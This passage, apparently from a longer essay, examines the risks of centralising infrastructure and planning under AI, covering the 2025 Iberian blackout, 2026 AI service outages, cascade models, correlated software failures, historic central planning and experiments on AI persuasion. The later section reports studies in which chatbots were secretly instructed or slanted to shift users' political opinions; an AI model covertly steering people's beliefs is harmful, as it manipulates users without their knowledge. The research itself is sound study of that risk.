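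A grid has to keep its voltage within limits. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power flows in Europe began to swing. Operators calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain.

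| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly as large solar and wind plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 MW start to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
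| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Plants disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. But these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused the next. Spanish rules made this worse by requiring renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already rising. Some plants also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

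Devices called shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them during the swings, when the voltage was low, and didn't have time to reconnect them by hand. The automatic emergency plans worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation and could not stop a surge in voltage. Chin and colleagues say that a system needs "requisite variety", enough different responses for the disturbances it may meet, and these plans lacked it.

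The Iberian blackout cut power to more than 50 million people. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and internet traffic fell by 83%, according to Pastucha in *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. Attempts to restart local power plants failed in several areas of Spain, which had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Telephones also failed at some power plants and local network companies, which slowed efforts to restore power. Portugal's grid was back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

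Esade's *Are we prepared for the next blackout in Spain?* counts at least five deaths, some of them after home ventilators stopped. The American energy research group EPRINC (2026) counts seven. Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of more than ten. CaixaBank estimated nearly €400 million, based on card payments and cash withdrawals (The Brussels Times, *Blackout cost Spain €400 million*, 2025). The Spanish government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). A business association estimated €1.6 billion, and the investment bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion.

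EPRINC blames reliance on intermittent power without enough controllable plants to back it up. The panel had far better data and found no single cause. In its simulations, more of the heavy spinning machinery found in conventional plants would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's. How renewable plants handled voltage did matter, but that resulted from rules and settings, which can be changed.

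The blackout partly supports more automation, since no human could have responded in time, and the panel recommends automatic switching for the reactors. But a reactor can switch itself on by measuring the local voltage, without instructions from a central AI. An AI trained on past European blackouts would also have had no example to follow, because ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that this was the first in which rising voltage and generators disconnecting reinforced each other in this way.

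### When AI providers fail

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three leading AI services failed. Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI reported problems at 10:43, and all three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m. Using two suppliers did not necessarily protect an organisation. Duke University's status page, *AI* (2026), shows that the university was already warning people about OpenAI when it added that Claude was having trouble too.

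Some of the overlap may have come from shared equipment. SpaceXAI blamed a problem at its site in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, as ITPro noted, but also uses other suppliers. OpenAI blamed its own routing error, and no company confirmed a common cause.

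Some users suspected that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has confirmed this, but it could happen to any group of services that back each other up. Suppose three providers each serve 100 million requests an hour and can handle 120 million. If one fails and its users divide equally between the other two, each will receive 150 million and may fail as well. A second supplier is a reliable backup only if it has enough spare capacity for everyone who would switch to it at once.

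Different models from one company can also fail together. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported errors on all its main models, from the largest to the smallest, and the problem lasted 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). A control room that kept a small Claude model as a backup for a large one could have lost both. Two days later, ChatGPT had problems for almost four and a half hours, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Both incidents affected only some users.

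An earlier outage was more severe. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes maintenance that knocked out both copies of a database at once. OpenAI's services needed the database to check who was making each request, so 75% of requests to ChatGPT failed at the peak, even though the models themselves were not at fault.

Operators will notice an outage quickly, but they may miss bad advice because it can look like good advice. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one in which shoppers could not check out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Financial Times reports that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon disputed the coverage. It said that AI-written code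 had caused none of the incidents and that only one had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error and said its systems had let the error spread too far. According to Fortune (2026), the company blamed a software deployment for the big outage that month, which drew more than 22,000 user reports.

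There is too little public evidence to blame AI for the outages as a group. But the one incident in which Amazon accepts that AI played a part is a small example of a shared AI system giving bad advice, which a person could have rejected but did not.

### When two networks depend on each other

Power grids and communications networks depend on each other, so damage can pass back and forth between them. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They were partly inspired by a 2003 blackout in Italy, in which power failures disabled communications equipment that the grid needed.

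In the model, each power station is paired with one communications hub, and neither can work without the other. Some power stations fail at the start, and their hubs fail with them. This may cut other hubs off from the main communications network. Those hubs then stop working and their power stations shut down, which may cut off more power stations. The process continues until nothing else fails.

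Let p be the share of power stations that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links each station has to others, and x the share still working at the end. If the links are random, a station has no link to the working part of the grid with probability e^(−kx). For a grid that does not depend on another network,

x = p(1 − e^(−kx)).

When the two networks depend on each other, the station's hub must also be linked to the working part of its own network. If hubs have the same average number of links, this adds a second factor of the same size:

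x = p(1 − e^(−kx))².

Squaring the term changes how the system fails. With four links per station, the equations give these results:

| Stations lost at the start | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when the initial damage reaches 75%. The dependent pair looks only somewhat weaker at first, but a little more damage destroys all of it. An operator who had seen it survive the loss of 30% of its stations would have little warning that losing 40% would destroy it.

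The model's assumptions make this result more likely. Every station depends on exactly one hub, which may be anywhere in the country, and stops as soon as it loses that hub. The model has no batteries or repairs. In a follow-up, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) showed that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough stations depend on the other network. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) found that the collapse is also gradual in networks laid out in a square grid where each station relies on the hub beside it. Real infrastructure is often closer to this layout, since a telephone mast usually gets its power from nearby.

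The spread of a power failure also depends on how electricity flows. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines and may overload them, even if every station is still connected. Korkali and colleagues (2017) built more realistic models in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. In all but the most extreme of them, coupling the grid more closely to its communications network made it less vulnerable, because operators could respond as the failure spread.

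The risk from a central AI therefore depends a lot on what a power station does when it loses contact with the AI. If the station shuts down, as in the original model, coupling the grid to an AI could be very dangerous. If it keeps running on safe settings stored locally, the AI may help on most days and do little harm when it goes offline.

### Do large providers fail less often?

When a small hospital's own server breaks, hardly anyone outside the hospital hears about it, yet a thousand such failures may do more harm than one outage that makes the news. A list of famous outages therefore cannot show that large providers are unreliable. A large provider can also afford specialists and spare equipment that the hospital can't.

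A central provider can also repair a fault everywhere at once. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide before it could erase an address in another region. If a thousand companies had been running their own copies of that software, each would have had to learn of the fault and fix it. CrowdStrike can likewise use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. But a provider that can send every customer a fix within minutes can also send out a fault just as fast, as CrowdStrike did on 19 July 2024.

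The third advantage is a view of the whole network. In Spain, thousands of rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. An operator with that information might have kept a larger safety margin.

Shared systems may therefore make the average service more reliable while making simultaneous losses worse. Public data can't show whether this is happening. AWS commits to publishing reports only on events with broad and significant effects. OpenAI averages its availability figures over all customers, models and types of error, according to its *Elevated error rates for gpt-6 Luna API requests* (2026). An average can't show whether a thousand customers each lost an hour on different days or all lost the same hour.

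A proper test would record, minute by minute, which essential services were down at a large sample of hospitals, utilities and banks, and which suppliers each one relied on. The records would need to start before the organisations moved to a shared provider. If they moved at different times, researchers could compare them as Cicala compared electricity markets. Suppose 100 hospitals were each down for ten hours a year when they ran their own servers and six hours a year after the move. Average downtime would have fallen by 40%, but the researchers would also need to know how often so many hospitals were down at once that patients had nowhere else to go.

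Even excellent records would provide little information about the rarest failures. If a country went twenty years without a national failure, the yearly risk could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a failure. For the worst cases, governments have to rely on near misses, simulations and deliberate tests.

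### Why a second AI may fail with the first

An obvious precaution is to have a second system, built by a different team, check or replace the first. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested how well this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working independently, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases.

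The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, about ten times as often. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this can happen without any copying. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular case. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a case picked at random is the average of θ², which equals

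(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying two programs' failure rates underestimates how often they fail together, unless every case is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of days are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those days and never on the others. Each program then fails on one day in 200. Multiplying the rates would give a joint failure on one day in 40,000, but the programs will actually fail together on one day in 400.

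Critics, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the method of using several versions, objected that the students had not followed a strict enough process. Professionals might well have made fewer mistakes, but some cases would still have been harder than others, so there is no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be independent.

Backups are still useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that three randomly chosen programs deciding by majority vote would have failed on about 37 cases in a million, 19 times fewer than the average program alone. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. A government that multiplied the failure rates of three AI systems could therefore be right to buy all three but far too optimistic about their combined safety.

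The better method is to run the main AI and its backup on the same difficult cases and count how often both fail. This matters more for AI than for the students' programs, because AI developers often train on much of the same data. A backup that works differently, such as a simple controller with fixed rules, may be less efficient on an ordinary day but more useful when the AI fails. Engineers would have to test this kind of backup too, since an ice storm may be hard for both the controller and the AI.

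### Isolation, staged updates and manual operation

Isolation kept the Iberian blackout from spreading. When the lines to France disconnected, Spain temporarily lost access to outside help, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The same lines later supplied power for the restart. A useful link is therefore one that can disconnect quickly in a failure and reconnect afterwards. For a central AI, this would mean giving each region its own copy, with separate data stores and passwords, and letting local equipment run safely if it lost contact.

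Limits on the speed of automated actions can also contain a fault. AWS is restricting how much capacity its health checks can remove at once. A grid operator could prevent an AI from cutting off more than, say, 2% of demand in ten minutes without human approval. A real emergency might require a larger cut, so local automatic protection would have to be exempt from the limit.

Staged updates start with a small group of computers and expand only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted this method after its failure and gave customers more control over when they receive files. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the 8 million computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed and the rest could have been spared. But staging leaves the computers updated last exposed for longer to the attack that the update was meant to stop.

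Staging also works only for faults that appear quickly. The July file crashed computers almost at once, but the mismatch behind it had gone unnoticed since February. An AI update with an error that mattered only in an ice storm could pass every stage in summer and be running in all regions by winter. Engineers could reduce this risk by testing each update on recordings of past emergencies, but these would not include an event without precedent, as the Iberian blackout was.

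People cannot take over during a collapse that lasts ninety seconds, but they did the recovery work in all three incidents: technicians deleted files, engineers restored the missing address, and grid operators reconnected one area to the next. The Iberian panel recommends realistic tests of restarting without outside power at least every three years, joint training for the companies involved, and telephones that work for 24 hours without the public network.

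Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer chances for anyone to step in. A shared AI would make it even harder to staff an emergency response, because regions whose systems failed at the same time could not lend one another their emergency crews.

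## The historical record of central economic planning

Spain restored its electricity within a day of the 2025 blackout, partly because the failure was obvious. Mistakes in economic planning can be much harder to see, and some governments have taken years to correct them. Whether AI would have helped depends on what went wrong. A planner may lack the computing power to work out a good plan, or may have enough but work from false information. In other cases, many people can see that a plan is failing, but nobody has the power to make the centre change it. AI could provide the missing computing power without solving the other two problems.

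The most important case is China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed an estimated 16.5 million to 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years, which moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and other industries. The state had banned private grain markets and private stores of grain, and it stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. Villagers ate in communal kitchens, so they had to live on whatever was left after the state collected its share of the harvest.

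### Why productive regions suffered most

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, used records from 19 provinces to estimate how much food was left in the countryside. The state took 24% of the 1959 harvest, up from 15% two years earlier, but that still left enough grain to give each rural person about 2,330 calories a day. They estimate that people needed about 1,870 for heavy work and healthy growth, and about 800 to stay alive. The 800 figure may be too low, but the average was above even the higher figure, so millions could have starved only if the food was very unevenly divided.

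Meng and colleagues found that provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates during China's Great Famine, the opposite of what one would expect. A province that grew twice as much grain as another with the same population had about 10% more deaths. In ordinary years, a province's grain output had no clear relationship with its death rate.

Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and output in years outside the Great Leap Forward. They also checked 511 counties against the 1990 census, which officials in 1959 could not have falsified. Counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors born during the famine.

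They attribute this to the state taking a larger share from productive regions and fixing the amounts in advance. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food, and one year in five harvests are 20% smaller. The planner calculates the average harvest and collects enough from each region to give all three places about 134 tonnes in an average year.

| Tonnes of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
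|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Amount the state collects every year | 106 | 29 | 0 |
| Food available in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food available in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, the country has 336 tonnes of grain, enough to give each place 112 tonnes. Yet people in Region A, which grew the most, go hungry. Harvests fall by the same percentage everywhere, so Region A loses the most grain, and the state still collects the full amount.

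China's government based its targets on forecasts from harvests two or more years earlier. Meng and colleagues reconstructed these forecasts and found that more people died where the real harvest fell further below them. They attribute 32–43% of the famine's deaths to this mechanism. The estimate is rough, and it can't separate the effect of taking too much grain from that of sending relief too late. By this estimate, more than half of the deaths had other causes. For example, Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attribute about 16% to politically radical officials who collected more grain.

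The government lacked a prompt and reliable figure for the harvest. Verifying one often took more than a year, most villages had no telephone, and a committee of about seven people made nearly all the decisions on grain. More computing power would not have helped much with a sum like this, since anyone who knew the size of the bad harvest could divide 336 by three. Faster communications would have reduced the delay.

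But fixed amounts also served to discourage lying, because a village gains nothing by lying if the state's share does not depend on that year's report. A faster planner that adjusted its demands to every report would give local leaders a reason to hide grain, just as an AI that divides antibiotics according to hospitals' claims gives the hospitals a reason to exaggerate.

### False harvests and punished critics

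Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, put more of the blame on lies. In the summer of 1958, local officials competed to announce record yields. The highest rice yield they claimed was equivalent to about 450 tonnes per hectare, while Chinese farmers today average about seven. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues had figures exaggerated their harvests that year, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to more than 300% in Shandong.

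China's leaders knew that some of the reported harvest was false. In November 1958, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. The leaders believed they had a surplus, so in 1959 they cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes.

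Accurate figures existed inside the government. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial offices to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them. Other warnings could not reach the leadership. There was no grain market, so prices could not rise when food ran short. Newspapers celebrated the reported record harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

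In July 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false reporting. The autumn grain collection was about three months away, so there was still time to reduce it. Mao purged him instead, and frightened local officials went on reporting good harvests.

Fan and colleagues tested who knew about the famine by comparing two kinds of decision about grain. Beijing decided how much grain moved between provinces, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. By 1959, officials in provinces with worse famine were selling more grain back, but Beijing did not start to favour those provinces until 1961. Provincial officials therefore seem to have known about the famine at least a year before Beijing acted.

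This test measures what leaders did, and a leader who knew about the deaths but accepted them would have moved the grain in the same way. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, because peasants were the Communist Party's main supporters and Mao eventually reversed the policy. After news of mass deaths in one prefecture reached him in October 1960, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961, when large-scale relief began.

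They also dispute that the collection system was inflexible. After floods in 1954, for instance, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent it grain from elsewhere. By their count, collections rose and fell with harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues estimate that for each kilogram per person that a harvest fell below the forecast, the grain villagers kept fell by about half a kilogram per person in ordinary years and 0.7 kilograms during the famine. The system was slow to adjust even in ordinary years, and it adjusted less during the famine, when the government was most misinformed.

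Some of the false information came from the top. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, studied the unrealistic yields that Beijing demanded from each county. The targets depended on location, so Liu and Zhou compared counties on either side of the lines where the targets changed. Where the target was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between counties), 18 more people per thousand died in 1960. Better reports from the villages would not have corrected targets based on Mao's ambitions.

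### Would a free press have prevented it?

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argues that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He points out that during China's famine, the government's policies went uncorrected for three years because there were no opposition parties, free newspapers or multiparty elections to challenge them. India was poorer in many ways, but it had all three and avoided famine after independence, even during the drought of 1973.

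Critics have found exceptions to the claim that democracies with a free press avoid famine. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that the Indian state of Bihar had a famine in 1966–67. Its death rate was 34% higher in 1967 than in 1968. Sudan had a free press and competitive elections in the late 1980s, but newspapers largely ignored the south, where people were starving. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) describes another famine in a country with a free press and attributes it to a breakdown in relations with foreign donors.

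These cases show that democracy does not guarantee protection, especially for people whom politicians and journalists overlook. They are weaker evidence against Sen's point about correcting mistakes. India's authorities declared a famine in Bihar in April 1967, whereas China's government exported grain for two years. The World Peace Foundation compared 22 famines and similarly found that, although 17 happened during conflicts, democratic institutions still offered ways to correct mistakes, which autocracies lacked.

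According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, a free press both informs the government and puts pressure on it. Mao later acknowledged the informing role, telling party officials that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". AI could give the government some of this information without a free press, but it would not put pressure on the government.

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 shows why pressure matters. *A Tale of Two Famines*, a Broadstreet essay by a co-author of the Chinese study, explains that the Soviet Union and China collected grain in much the same way. When Soviet officials verified the low harvest in 1932, the government ordered them to meet the quotas anyway and arrested those who didn't. It denied the famine until the 1980s. According to the essay, the Soviet leaders acted this way because they relied on the support of workers and could do without that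 of peasants, while China's leaders could not. *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) argues more generally that letting people starve can be politically rational for a government that wants to maximise its support.

### The Soviet network that was never built

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, thought the Soviet Union's problem was paperwork. In the early 1960s he warned that planning was becoming so complicated that it would occupy the entire adult population by 1980. He proposed a national computer network, later called OGAS, with a centre in Moscow and up to 200 regional centres and 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. The network would let planners see what each factory had and needed, and revise their plans as conditions changed.

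The government never built the full network. In 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, rejected it and settled for separate computer systems in factories and ministries. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry between ministries, which did not want to give up control of their budgets and information.

OGAS therefore provides no evidence on whether a computer can run an economy. It does show that a dictatorship may be unable to centralise information, because officials gain power by withholding it. A government that wanted a central AI for electricity, transport and health could meet the same resistance from its own departments.

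A finished OGAS could have tested the argument about computing power, because engineers could have given the same figures to the network and to human planners and compared the plans. But the network would have sent managers' false reports to Moscow faster without correcting them. Soviet managers who exceeded a target could expect a higher one the next year, so they had good reason to hide spare capacity.

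### Chile's telex network

Chile built a small system, Cybersyn, to help manage nationalised companies. In 1971 Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to manage them, and it hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. Factories sent figures such as output and absenteeism to Santiago by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. A computer program checked the figures for unusual changes from earlier ones. If it found one, the factory's managers had a set time to fix the problem before the program alerted the level above them. Beer intended this rule to protect local control.

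The telex network faced a major test in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and cut off supplies. Officials used it to find out which goods were short, which trucks were still running and which roads were open. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) reports that the network carried about 2,000 messages a day.

This is reasonable evidence that quick reports from many places help people coordinate in an emergency, but not that planning by computer works, since people read the messages and made the decisions. Cybersyn's now-famous futuristic control room was not yet finished. The network did not end the strike, which lasted until Allende brought military officers into the cabinet in November. Nobody knows how much worse the shortages would have been if officials had relied on telephones.

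The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it covered most of the nationalised companies. The project had run for less than two years, during severe inflation and political conflict, so Chile's economic results can't show whether it worked. Connecting the factories in stages would have allowed a fairer test, like Cicala's comparison of electricity markets.

### What better measurement could change

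More than 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths happened in centrally planned economies, according to Meng and colleagues. But these countries were also dictatorships, most were poor, and their leaders were forcing peasants into collective farms for ideological reasons, so the total cannot show how much harm planning did by itself. Chile is a useful exception because it had elections and opposition newspapers, but its Cybersyn project was too small and too brief to settle the question.

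Comparisons within China are more informative, because every province had the same rulers and ideology. They show that the rules for collecting grain affected who died under that dictatorship, but not that similar rules would have killed people in a democracy, where villagers could have protested or voted the government out. Even in China, the state collected grain for decades and had only one such famine. A state that controlled all of people's food is also very different from an AI that schedules power plants.

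AI and modern sensors would have made some of the lies much harder to tell. The model that Meng and colleagues built from weather, soil, land and population explained 93% of the variation in harvests outside the Great Leap Forward. A planner with such a model could have dismissed a reported yield of 450 tonnes per hectare at once. The model might still have overestimated the 1959 harvest, because it didn't account for workers leaving the fields to make steel. Satellite photographs of the crops could now help correct such an error.

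Hospitals would be harder for a central AI to check than power grids, where meters record almost everything. Worsening care may not show up for months, and may then show up only in records that the hospital's own staff keep.

Accurate measurements also have to reach someone willing and able to act on them. In China, the provincial statisticians had the real figures but withheld them. Whoever controlled a central AI could hide its findings just as easily, unless an independent body could read the same sensors and publish what it found.

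After the famine, China kept its system of quotas but took much less grain, about 10% of the harvest by 1965. Villages could then build up reserves, so a wrong forecast no longer meant starvation. The state had to give up grain it could otherwise have used for industry, but it didn't need better computers or more honest officials. An AI instructed to minimise costs might eliminate such reserves, because they look like waste in any year when the forecast is right.

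## Experiments on whether AI brings people's beliefs together

The false harvest reports of 1958 agreed because officials copied one another's exaggerations. Supporters of a central AI hope instead that people will accept the same facts because they get them from one well-informed source. Nobody has tested this with an AI that runs infrastructure, but researchers have run experiments, mostly on political opinions, in which AI helped people write, summarised history for them, argued with them or drafted statements for a group. In several of these experiments, AI changed people's opinions within minutes, but such changes don't necessarily bring people closer to agreement.

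### Average opinion, spread and accuracy

Suppose five residents estimate the chance that a flood barrier will last the winter, and the true chance is 70%. The table shows three ways an AI might change their estimates.

| | Estimates (%) | Average | Gap between highest and lowest | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 50 | 60 | 24 |
| Everyone goes up by ten points | 30, 50, 60, 70, 90 | 60 | 60 | 18 |
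| Everyone moves halfway to 50 | 35, 45, 50, 55, 65 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Everyone accepts a figure of 30 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

Adding ten points to every estimate makes the residents more accurate, but they disagree as much as before. If they all accept 30%, they agree perfectly but have the largest error. If everyone moves halfway to 50%, their disagreement halves but the average stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change.

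Most experiments on belief measure the average belief, the spread of beliefs or both. They rarely measure accuracy, because questions such as how much aid to give Ukraine have no agreed answer. Accuracy would be easier to measure for infrastructure, since forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand can be compared with actual demand.

### Writing assistants that changed people's minds

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) tested an AI that suggests how to finish a sentence. More than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. In the first, they wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. Some saw suggestions that favoured testing, some wrote without help, and others read a list of arguments for testing that the AI had written beforehand. The second experiment covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified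 organisms and votes for people convicted of serious crimes.

People who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the list of arguments had a smaller effect. About three-quarters of the people the AI helped called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

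The experiments extended *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which found a similar shift among 1,506 people writing about social media. Both teams measured opinions after a single writing task, so they can't show how long the change lasts.

Half a point is a large effect for a tool that people hardly notice, but it is a change in the average, and it occurred across political leanings. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty both move half a point in the same direction, they disagree as much as before. Two assistants with opposite biases could create disagreement. If half of a like-minded group used one and half used the other, the halves would end up almost a point apart.

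### Accurate summaries with a slant

Williams-Ceci and colleagues built the bias into their assistant on purpose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested whether an ordinary chatbot has a similar effect when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. The accounts came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. All the AI's accounts were accurate, but the researchers told it to give some of them a liberal or conservative slant. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

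| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| AI, no slant requested | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| AI, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| AI, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The ordinary AI summary moved the average a tenth of a point in the liberal direction, which is 14% of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the AI summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary made no difference. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summary had no clear effect on any of them, so the overall result is weaker than the results for the slanted versions.

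Slanting a summary of accurate facts can leave disagreement unchanged or increase it. The liberal summary moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, so the average shifted but the distance between the groups stayed about the same. The conservative summary moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no measurable effect on liberals, which left the two groups further apart.

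Karell suggested in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that such small effects could compound if people use chatbots often. That is possible, but the experiment covered only one sitting, and further summaries with the same slant might have very little additional effect.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, explicitly instructed a chatbot to reduce disagreement. In December 2024, 811 American adults rated their support for aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter left out anyone who chose 4, which meant keeping aid at its current level. The others talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Half, chosen at random, got a version with hidden instructions to persuade them to choose 4, along with fact-checked arguments for each side. The rest got a version instructed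 to validate their opinions and leave them more confident.

On average, the persuasive version brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the validating version. Among people who used the persuasive version, the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, while the gap in the comparison group did not change. Most people in both groups kept their original opinion, so the whole effect came from a minority. The persuasive version also made people slightly less certain and better able to understand their opponents, but it did not make them like their opponents more.

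About a month later, Walter contacted the participants again under a different researcher's name, with a survey designed to look unrelated. About 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that AI can reduce disagreement for more than a few hours.

A second trial, with 838 participants, suggests that the arguments mattered more than the AI. Walter compared the chatbot with a page of text and with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they changed their partner's mind. All three used the same arguments about immigration. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most, but Walter found no significant difference in how much the three reduced polarisation. Each reduced it by roughly 10 percentage points, half as much as he reported for the first trial.

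One weakness of the second trial was that every group received some kind of persuasion. People often answer a question slightly differently the second time, and since nobody started at the middle, some of those random changes would have brought people closer to it anyway. Walter therefore had good evidence that the chatbot did about as well as the text, but less evidence of how well either worked.

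*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) used a better comparison, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, people who talked to a chatbot that opposed their most extreme view had less extreme opinions afterwards than the comparison group. If the chatbot also asked questions and acknowledged their position, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them.

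Neither study shows that people's opinions became more accurate. Walter chose the midpoint as a neutral reference point, not because it was correct, and a differently worded scale would have had a different midpoint. For some infrastructure decisions, the middle may be the worst choice. Suppose half of a dam's engineers think it is sound and half think it is about to fail. A chatbot that persuaded them all to lower the reservoir slightly would waste water if the dam was sound and might not save the town below if it wasn't.

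### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, let the group decide where the common ground was. Their system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a small group write a statement that its members can endorse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, describes how it works:

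1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
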